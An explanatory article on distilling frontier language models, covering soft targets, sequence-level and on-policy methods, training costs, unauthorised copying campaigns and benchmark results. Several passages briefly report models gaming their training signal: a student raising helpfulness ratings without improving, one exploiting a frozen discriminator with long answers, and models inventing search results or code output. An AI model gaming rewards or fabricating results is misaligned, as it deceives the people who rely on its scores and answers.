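# Distillation of frontier AI models: how capability spreads through copied outputs

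## What distillation is and what an outsider can copy

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers developed it to make models cheaper to run, since a small network trained on a very large one's outputs can perform nearly as well at a fraction of the cost. The two models can belong to different companies, so a developer behind the frontier can buy access to a leading model, collect its answers and train on them. Since 2025, American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.

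When a follower trains on a leader's answers, the leader's abilities and faults may well not spread together, because distillation does not copy everything equally. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, note that a student can match its teacher in task accuracy and still differ substantially from it in truthfulness and ethical judgement. Much depends on what the student's developer can see of the teacher. Sometimes the developer can see the whole model, but a paying customer of a closed model usually sees text and little else.

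### Models, training and access

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some developers publish the weights, as Alibaba does for many of its Qwen models. Anyone can download these "open weights" models and see their token probabilities. The makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini keep those models' weights on their own machines and sell access through an API, an interface that takes requests from a customer's program and sends back replies.

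The first stage of training, a very long one on general text, produces a base model that has picked up language, world knowledge and some reasoning but does not yet behave like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then supplies example answers and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes many attempts at a difficult question, without example answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) describes this training as making correct attempts more probable and incorrect ones less so. Reasoning models, which rely heavily on this kind of training, write out their step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, but the big closed providers show customers only a summary of it.

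### Copying the probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and its classic form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They observed that the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier may assign only a tiny probability to a picture of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the network generalises. The label "BMW" contains none of this information, so they trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they named soft targets.

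A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and the informative remainder is then too small to influence training. Hinton and his co-authors dealt with this by dividing every score zᵢ by a temperature T before turning scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the usual calculation; a higher T flattens the result. Teacher and student use the same raised temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards. Writing pᵢ for the teacher's softened probabilities and qᵢ for the student's, the student minimises the cross-entropy

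L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when the two sets agree. Where the correct labels are known, the three researchers added a second term for them with a lower weight, and multiplied the soft term by T² to make up for its gradients, which shrink as 1/T².

In a simple example, the vocabulary has three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "carrot", and the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher's scores for the tokens are 6, 3 and 0, and the student's are 3, 0 and 0.

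| Token | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 95.0% | 66.5% | 57.6% |
| Sydney | 4.7% | 24.5% | 21.2% |
| carrot | 0.2% | 9.0% | 21.2% |

The loss at T = 3 is 0.886, against a minimum of 0.832 for a student that matches the teacher exactly. The gradient on each score is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, so training raises the student's score for "Canberra", slightly raises its score for "Sydney", and lowers its score for "carrot". If the target were only the label "Canberra", training would lower the scores for "Sydney" and "carrot" by the same amount, so the student would learn the capital but not that "Sydney" is a more reasonable mistake than "carrot".

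The effect can be large. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors and a smaller student network made 146. When Hinton and colleagues added the teacher's soft targets to the student's training and changed nothing else, the student made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias setting, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned to recognise them from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

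### Copying the text

To use soft targets a developer needs the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, arrived at a form that does without them, although their aim was only to shrink translation systems. They first applied the soft-target loss at each word of a sentence. Then they treated the whole sentence as the unit:

L = −Σₜ p(t | s) log q(t | s)

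Here s is the source sentence, t runs over every possible translation, and p and q are again the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The number of possible translations grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute this sum. Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's whole distribution with one sentence, ŷ, the most probable translation that a search through the teacher's outputs turned up:

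L ≈ −log q(ŷ | s)

The formula no longer includes the teacher's probabilities. It is now the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's translation in place of a human translator's. The method is to train a teacher, have it translate the training set, and train the student on the translations.

The chosen sentence looks like a very poor approximation of the teacher's output distribution, since in the German–English experiment it held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Students trained on whole sentences still beat those trained on word probabilities when translating from English to German, and roughly equalled them from Thai to English. The best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

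Developers of chat and reasoning models usually sample answers from the teacher instead of searching for the most likely one. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, points out that sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so training on them has the same objective as training on the full probabilities. But learning the distribution from text is slower. In the Canberra example, a copier who sees only text would need to ask about 20 times, on average, to get "Sydney" once, and more than 400 times to get "carrot". Fine-tuning on the teacher's text is still the dominant approach when the teacher is closed, according to *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

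### Marking the student's own attempts

A student that learns from a fixed set of texts learns in situations that somebody else created. In use it has to continue its own writing, and one early slip can put it somewhere the training examples never went, where further slips become more likely. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, took a remedy from imitation learning, a field with roots in robotics. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its own token probabilities at every position of that answer. The loss is

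L = average over prompts x, and over answers y that the student writes, of (1/|y|) Σₙ D(pₙ ‖ qₙ)

where |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and pₙ and qₙ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the nth token, given what the student has written so far. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two agree.

Later work mostly reverses the order of p and q in the divergence. The most common implementation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), is also the lightest, and checks only the token that the student chose. Each token yₙ then earns the reward

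rₙ = log pₙ(yₙ) − log qₙ(yₙ)

which is positive if the teacher finds the token more probable than the student did. At normal temperature the student in the Canberra example gives "carrot" 4.5% where the teacher gives it 0.2%, so writing "carrot" costs the student about 3 points. Writing "Canberra" earns it 0.04.

Thinking Machines compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves. In one of the company's examples, a small Qwen student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. A larger Qwen teacher penalises the phrases where the reasoning goes wrong but barely penalises the wrong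 final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the earlier reasoning.

The article also quotes figures from Qwen's developers, who started with a student model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 GPU hours. On-policy distillation has since become a core technique in the later stages of training.

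### What a customer of an API can use

| Form | What the student's developer needs from the teacher | Possible with text alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | Probabilities for each token of a training text | No |
| Sequence-level distillation | Written answers | Yes |
| Standard on-policy distillation | Probabilities for tokens that the student wrote | No |

Open weights allow all three, though it is hard to compare probabilities between two models that split text into different tokens. Closed services mostly withhold token probabilities. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models on its cloud lists them as unsupported for reasoning models, and a post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message to expect from the GPT-5 series. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user describes getting probabilities from both models with reasoning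 switched off. But those probabilities cover only tokens that GPT wrote itself, and on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student wrote.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to run on-policy distillation on text alone. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a separate model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student is rewarded for answers that the discriminator scores like the teacher's, and the discriminator keeps training alongside it. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student soon learned to exploit it with very long answers. They collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 prompts and used them to train a Qwen student with 14 billion weights, whose score on a test of chat quality rose from 50.0 to 52.1. Plain fine-tuning on the same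 responses raised it to 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7. GPT-4o awarded the scores, and the student was within two points of its teacher before any distillation, so a tie on this test is little evidence that the student can match the teacher on hard problems.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, used harder problems and got a more striking result. In their method, the teacher writes several solutions and compares them with the student's current attempts. It uses the comparison to list criteria, then grades each attempt on each one. Their main experiment used a Qwen teacher with open weights, so they could directly compare text access with probability access. Before training, the student averaged 15.6% on four competition-mathematics tests, while the teacher averaged 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student's average to 17.3%,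 standard on-policy distillation with token probabilities raised it to 32.8%, and the text-only grading method raised it to 45.9%.

If that holds for larger students and other subjects, withholding token probabilities protects a closed model much less than the table above suggests. The evidence so far covers only one small student and one subject, and the discriminator method did poorly when Hong and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.2 as teacher, adding about three points on the 2024 AIME while grading added 41. Grading also needs the teacher at every training step, so an outsider would have to keep sending requests throughout training instead of collecting a set of answers once. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the cheaper discriminator method more stable by also training the discriminator on answers from earlier versions of the student.

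### Who may distil what

The formulas are the same whoever uses them, and the method itself is standard and lawful. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of copying its model Claude, but calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory against Chinese distillation campaigns. They also recognise the technique as legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The critics object to copying without permission.

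A company that distils its own models needs no permission and has full access to them, including the weights and the full reasoning traces. Anthropic says frontier developers routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models for customers. Distillation is also authorised when the teacher's owner allows it through a licence. For example, Thinking Machines first trained its student on answers from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released under a permissive licence.

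Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the terms set by the teacher model's owner. Companies and agencies also write of "illicit" or "adversarial" distillation and of "distillation attacks", labels that tend to imply more than a breach of terms. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, attributes adversarial distillation to "malicious actors" with covert or indirect access, yet says only that it "often" violates terms of use or a licence. A start-up that openly fine-tunes a model on a competitor's answers, in breach of contract but without ill intent, fits the first definition better than the Forum's. The Forum concedes that every copying technique it lists, from asking for step-by-step reasoning to having a model grade answers, also has benign uses, which makes unauthorised distillation hard to detect from the requests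 alone.

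## How a competitor turns another model's answers into training, and what it costs

A developer with text access to a closed model has to use that model's replies to change the weights of its own model. Javaheri and colleagues point out that the training pipelines companies use on a competitor's model are unknown, but the steps are familiar because developers go through them with their own models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives one of the fullest accounts. It explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek built the reasoning model R1 and then used the same training examples to make six smaller models.

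### From a list of questions to a trained model

The developer first chooses prompts, which can come from public datasets, textbooks or its own users' conversations. Good prompts have checkable answers and are hard for the student, because it learns little from problems it can already solve. The main danger is that test questions end up among the prompts, which raises the student's scores without making it more capable. DeepSeek took its mathematics prompts only from competitions held before 2023 and removed texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but it concedes that this word matching misses paraphrases.

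Next, the competitor sends each prompt to the teacher model, often several times, and collects the raw replies. Repeating a prompt helps because a model that samples its replies may solve a hard problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Much of the risk at this step comes from the teacher's owner, who may block accounts, hide the model's reasoning or alter the replies.

The developer then filters the collected answers into a training set. DeepSeek sampled several replies to each problem and kept only the correct ones. When a simple rule could not check a reply, DeepSeek had another of its models compare it with the reference answer. It also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects. A developer also has to remove duplicates, since fifty near-copies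 of one solution would count fifty times in training. Checking only the final answer lets through lucky guesses with faulty reasoning, and filtering tends to remove the hardest problems because few replies to them are correct.

The competitor then uses supervised fine-tuning to train a base model on the filtered examples, producing a student that writes much as the teacher does. DeepSeek went through its 800,000 examples two or three times. The student can be capable but unreliable, because the fine-tuning loss heavily penalises it for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote. It therefore spreads its probability over many approaches, including some that it cannot carry out. In experiments on mathematics by Javaheri and colleagues, fine-tuned students solved more problems than students trained by reinforcement learning when both had many attempts, but usually fewer when both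 had only one.

Reinforcement learning makes the student more reliable, and it needs no further text from the teacher. It takes the fine-tuned student, a set of problems and a way to score attempts. In DeepSeek's method the student makes a group of attempts at each question, 16 in R1's case, and attempt i with reward rᵢ receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

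Training then favours the attempts with a positive advantage. Suppose a correct attempt gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the student learns nothing from the question.

Copied answers are useful even when they leave the student mediocre. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text only has to make the student succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 10%, the chance is 81%. Javaheri and colleagues compared the methods on students of at most 3 billion weights and found that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

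Reinforcement learning fails when the score is a poor measure of quality. DeepSeek trained a model to rate helpfulness and used its ratings as rewards. The ratings kept rising while the student got worse at competitive programming, because it had learned to raise its ratings without improving its answers. DeepSeek used these ratings only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, and scored mathematics and code with fixed rules.

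### What there is to collect

A competitor can ask the model it copies for more than final answers, which on their own teach style, format and facts. Final answers suit tasks such as translation or customer service, where the answer itself demonstrates the skill, but a model learns almost nothing about how to solve a mathematics problem from the number at the end. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026). The article describes Alibaba researchers who used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the replies before training smaller Qwen models on them.

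Training on reasoning traces teaches a model how to work through a problem, including how to notice a mistake and go back. These traces are expensive to produce without copying another model. A developer can pay people to write down how they think through problems, have several models debate, or search through many solution paths and combine the useful ones. Competitors therefore try to get a closed model to write its hidden reasoning in its visible reply. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Alibaba of doing this with Claude and converting the results into fine-tuning data for Qwen.

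An agent's transcript records the model's commands, the tools' output and what the model did next. A student model can learn from it when to call a tool, how to read an error message and how to recover from the error. Anthropic says the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi took coding sessions that customers had run on Xiaomi's models and replayed them through Claude. A transcript shows only one path through a task, so a student model also needs a working environment where it can try other actions and see the results. Anthropic says Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct such environments from the transcripts too.

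The teacher can grade the student's own attempts, so the student learns which was better even in areas such as essay writing, where no fixed rule can decide. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude's grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained on grades can pick up the grader's errors and tastes, or learn to exploit them, as R1 did with DeepSeek's helpfulness ratings. Javaheri and colleagues count training on grades as improving a rival model without distillation, but the broader definition used here includes it because the grades are outputs of the teacher.

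A teacher can also write new tasks, each with a problem, a solution and tests that check an attempt. The student learns by attempting these tasks, which makes them valuable for reinforcement learning, where training uses up tens of thousands of them. The student can also find solutions the teacher never showed it, but a faulty test will reward wrong answers for as long as training goes on. Anthropic says that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and also score and filter its training data.

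### A small documented case

The AsiaOne article singles out a project led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which shows how little material a competitor may need. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported two experiments in copying it. Both used supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, on Qwen models with 72 billion weights.

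In one mathematics experiment, the team gathered olympiad-level problems and kept only those with numerical answers, removing any that depended on images, asked for a proof or had no labelled answer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote the existing solutions as longer, step-by-step ones. The team fine-tuned a mathematical Qwen model first on these solutions, to adapt it to long answers, and then on answers distilled from o1. The resulting model solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, while OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12. The paper's subtitle describes this result as "surpassing" o1-preview.

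The title overstates the result. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher was a different model, o1-mini, which solved 21 problems. A lead of one problem over o1-preview could easily be luck, and the comparison omits the Qwen model's score before training, so it cannot show how much the copied answers contributed.

The other experiment is the one Reuters describes. The team selected about 5,000 of the distilled answers in which the model reviewed and corrected its own work. GPT-4o mini translated them into Chinese, which gave 10,750 question-and-answer pairs across the two languages. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general assistant, on the pairs.

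All the training examples were mathematical, but the student also changed in other areas. Three experts rated its answers to 100 questions, mostly about long-term planning. Their average rating rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. Its accuracy fell slightly on two tests of factual knowledge and from 69.1% to 62.7% on a third. The team found that the student had begun to write as if it were using a search engine, which it did not have, and to make up the results. Its score on one of three safety tests also dropped, from 92.0 to 86.5.

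Copying on this scale costs very little. At 10,000 tokens per answer, roughly what o1-mini wrote for each AIME problem, and a high price of 50 dollars per million tokens, 5,000 answers would cost 2,500 dollars, though the team had to select them from a larger set. Huang and colleagues warned that a student model trained with their method cannot surpass its teacher, and that researchers who rely on copying may stop learning how to make advances themselves. Citing OpenAI's terms of use, they said the work was strictly for research and that they would not fully disclose it.

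### What the answers cost

Companies work on a much larger scale. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges with Claude by the Chinese developer MiniMax. It did not publish their length, so any estimate of the bill needs assumptions:

C = N × (I × p_in + O × p_out) / 1,000,000

Here N is the number of exchanges, I and O are the input and output tokens in each, and p_in and p_out are the prices in dollars per million tokens. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists Claude Sonnet 4 among the models that MiniMax distilled. Anthropic's batch prices for Sonnet 4 were $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, a 50% discount from the full prices of $3 and $15.

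If each reply was 4,000 tokens long, the 13 million replies came to 52 billion tokens and cost $780,000. That length seems a reasonable guess, though low for reasoning. DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and averages ranged from about 1,400 for general subjects to 7,400 for code.

| Assumptions for 13 million exchanges | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 output tokens, input ignored | – | $780,000 | $780,000 |
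| 1,000 input and 4,000 output tokens | $39,000 | $780,000 | $819,000 |
| The same, sent in batches | $19,500 | $390,000 | $409,500 |
| 1,000 input and 8,000 output tokens | $39,000 | $1,560,000 | $1,599,000 |
| Agent sessions: 30,000 input and 4,000 output tokens | $1,170,000 | $780,000 | $1,950,000 |
| The same, with nine-tenths of the input cached | $252,000 | $780,000 | $1,032,000 |
| Agent sessions, uncached, at $10 for input and $50 for output | $3,900,000 | $2,600,000 | $6,500,000 |

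The rows for agent sessions probably come closest, because Anthropic says MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use. An agent's program usually sends the whole session back to the model at every step, so the input soon outgrows the output. Caching removes most of the cost of resending it. Anthropic charges a quarter more than the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the normal price each time a customer reuses it. The last row uses Anthropic's list prices for Claude Mythos 5.1, an expensive model with limited availability.

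Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has reported, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted the more expensive Opus models. *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026), a third-party guide, lists Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If each exchange used 1,000 input and 4,000 output tokens, the campaign would have cost about $16 million at those prices.

These are list prices, and the companies may well have paid less. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. Anthropic says the resellers these developers used often relied on stolen cards and stolen API keys. Prices for new models are also not rising. The cache prices Anthropic lists for Sonnet 5.5 imply an input price of 2 dollars per million tokens, compared with 3 dollars for Sonnet 4.

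### What copying leaves to pay for

The follower still needs a model to train. The Shanghai team used a free one from Alibaba, but a company that wants its own base model must pay much more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) itemises the cost of training one and is the source of the widely quoted figure of 5.6 million dollars. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and trained both on H800 chips, which it priced at 2 dollars per hour. The table also includes a reinforcement learning stage at MiniMax, with figures from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

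| Stage | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: training the base model | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3: extending it to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **DeepSeek-V3: total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| DeepSeek-R1: further training on top of V3's base model | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| MiniMax-M1: reinforcement learning | 258,000 | $530,000 |

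Fine-tuning on copied text adds almost nothing to this cost. V3's pre-training took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, training a model of V3's size on MiniMax's assumed 52 billion tokens once would take about 9,400 GPU hours and cost about $19,000, though long examples would make it somewhat slower.

The teacher model runs on its owner's machines, and fine-tuning on its replies takes little computing power. A competitor needs most of its own computing power for the base model and for reinforcement learning, so chip controls would limit what it can build around the copied answers much more than they would limit the copying. This bears on one of Anthropic's arguments for limiting China's access to chips, that copying at scale itself requires advanced chips.

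The 2.8 million GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated 2.5 million from the model's size and the amount of training text. But the 5.6 million dollar cost covers only the final training run. DeepSeek wrote that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes wages, since it is just GPU hours multiplied by a rental price.

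Those omissions can be large, which is why *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, criticises quoting a single dollar figure. Its developers had to run many experiments to find reinforcement learning settings that suited their base model, lost days to unstable hardware and repeatedly stopped between stages to evaluate the model. Copying probably saves a follower most on this kind of work, because with good reasoning traces it can skip much of the search for a method that produces them.

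The NSA, CISA and FBI have a different objection to the 5.6 million dollar figure, which they call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek acquired by distilling American models. DeepSeek says that an internal version of R1 produced V3's reasoning examples, and that an older DeepSeek model produced most of the others, which human annotators then checked. Even if the agencies are right about the source, the data need not have cost much. A purchase as large as MiniMax's, at 819,000 dollars, would have raised the total from 5.6 to 6.4 million dollars.

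The objection is stronger if "true cost" includes what the American companies spent on developing the teacher models. A follower's accounts leave out that spending, and the agencies do not estimate it. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for V3 and R1. According to Price Per Token's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 API Pricing 2026* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, nine months after DeepSeek published the 5.6 million dollar figure. It could only have helped to train later versions, whose costs the figure never covered.

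## How much ability the student gains

In 2023 the best evidence suggested that a student picks up its teacher's style but little of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

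The crowd workers were responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time. The student did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT itself when given the prompt again. One student's explanation of a reinforcement learning algorithm was completely wrong, even though it had the same opening overview, list of differences and closing summary as ChatGPT's.

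Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pre-training and that fine-tuning teaches it to use them. They advised developers to build better base models instead of copying. Their conclusion was reasonable for small students trained on everyday conversations, but it did not account for reasoning traces. A base model may have learned every theorem a problem requires and still fail because it commits to an answer too early or never checks its work. A trace demonstrates the missing procedure, so training on it can help the student use what it has already learned.

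### Copying a strong reasoning model

DeepSeek tested this in its work on R1 by training two copies of a Qwen base model with 32 billion weights. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems. DeepSeek fine-tuned the other on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, without reinforcement learning.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
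|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (easier competition problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy scored higher on every test than the copy trained with reinforcement learning. On the AIME, it closed 78% of the gap between that copy and R1. DeepSeek concluded that a small model gains more from copying a strong one than from its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which needs far more computing power and may still not match distillation. It added that surpassing the best existing models would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

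DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning traces, whereas a customer of a closed model normally gets only summaries. The scores therefore show how much a student can gain from good traces, and an outsider may gain less.

### A study that found the opposite

Javaheri and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eight small models in 2026, and reinforcement learning did better in seven of them. The scores below are averages over three mathematics tests, which range from school word problems to competition questions. Some scores are missing because the team lacked the computing power to add reinforcement learning to the larger distilled students.

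| Student | Base model | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation alone | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 24.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 72.6% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 65.2% | 79.3% | 84.7% | – |
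| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 24.3% | 19.8% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.1% | 64.7% | 36.6% | – |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 14.7% | 13.5% | 21.5% |

The combination did best in all five students that received it, but for two of the Qwen models its lead over reinforcement learning alone was only half a point, which could be noise. For Llama and Gemma, which started from much lower scores, the lead was six to seven points.

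The two studies probably disagree because their teachers were so different. R1 has 671 billion weights and scored 33 points higher on the AIME than DeepSeek's student did after its own reinforcement learning. Most of the students in the later study learned from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which had gone through the same kind of reinforcement learning as they did. A student half the size of such a teacher can learn little from it that it could not learn through reinforcement learning alone.

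The amount of training also differed. DeepSeek made repeated passes over long traces, while Javaheri and colleagues made one pass over a set with one solution per question and answers of at most 2,048 tokens. Because the studies differ in all these respects at once, comparing them cannot establish which difference matters most. A company copying a frontier model would be closer to DeepSeek's situation, since it would have a very strong teacher and many traces. It could also use both methods, so it would have little reason to choose between them.

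### Occasional success and reliable success

Javaheri and colleagues' explanation for why the combination works depends on a distinction between what a model can do sometimes and what it does reliably. Pass@1 is a model's accuracy when it gets one attempt at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a particular problem, its pass@k on that problem is

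pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems. In practice researchers do not know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to every question and reported results up to k = 128.

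The following table uses invented numbers for three students on a test of ten problems.

| Student | Chance of solving each problem | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 90% on five problems, 0% on five | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Distillation alone | 60% on four, 15% on six | 33% | 68% | 96% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 95% on four, 80% on four, 0% on two | 70% | 80% | 80% |

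The distilled student does worst on a single attempt, but it occasionally solves each of the ten problems, so reinforcement learning has some success to reinforce on all of them. The student trained by reinforcement learning alone never solves five of the problems, so more reinforcement learning cannot help it with those. The student in the last row can no longer solve two of the problems, because reinforcement learning can also suppress approaches that rarely worked.

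The real students showed the same pattern, and sometimes the combination had the highest pass@k as well as the highest pass@1. A high pass@k is little use to someone who cannot tell which of 128 answers is right, but a developer with an answer key can build on it.

The mathematics behind this comes down to the order of two terms. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimises, on average, the divergence D(p ‖ q), where p is the teacher's distribution over answers and q is the student's, which is why the student spreads its probability so widely. Reinforcement learning, in a common form with a bonus for variety, maximises

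E[r] + βH(q)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, H(q) measures how varied the student's answers are, and β sets the size of the bonus. Now imagine a nearly perfect teacher p*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/β), so that with β = 0.1 a correct answer is about 22,000 times as likely as a wrong one. Writing out the divergence with the student first gives

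D(q ‖ p*) = −H(q) − E[r]/β + constant

which is the reinforcement learning objective divided by −β, apart from the constant. Maximising the objective therefore minimises D(q ‖ p*). That divergence penalises the student heavily for writing wrong answers but only mildly for neglecting some of the correct ones, so the student can settle on a few methods that work.

This also explains the one model in the study that did better with distillation, Qwen2.5-Math. It often writes Python code and then makes up the output, because it can't run the code. Reinforcement learning can only select among methods a model already tries, and since the invented output is often correct, it strengthened this habit. The teacher's solutions, which contained no code, supplied a better method, and the distilled student dropped the habit.

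### What limits the gain

The student's size matters a great deal. DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models on the same examples, and their AIME scores rose with size:

| Student | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% |

The quality of the base model matters too. In the Javaheri study, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion had the same teacher, but after distillation Qwen scored 80.1% and Llama 36.6%. Most of that difference existed before distillation. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that a larger base model improved results much more than additional ChatGPT data did, and that part of their conclusions has held up well.

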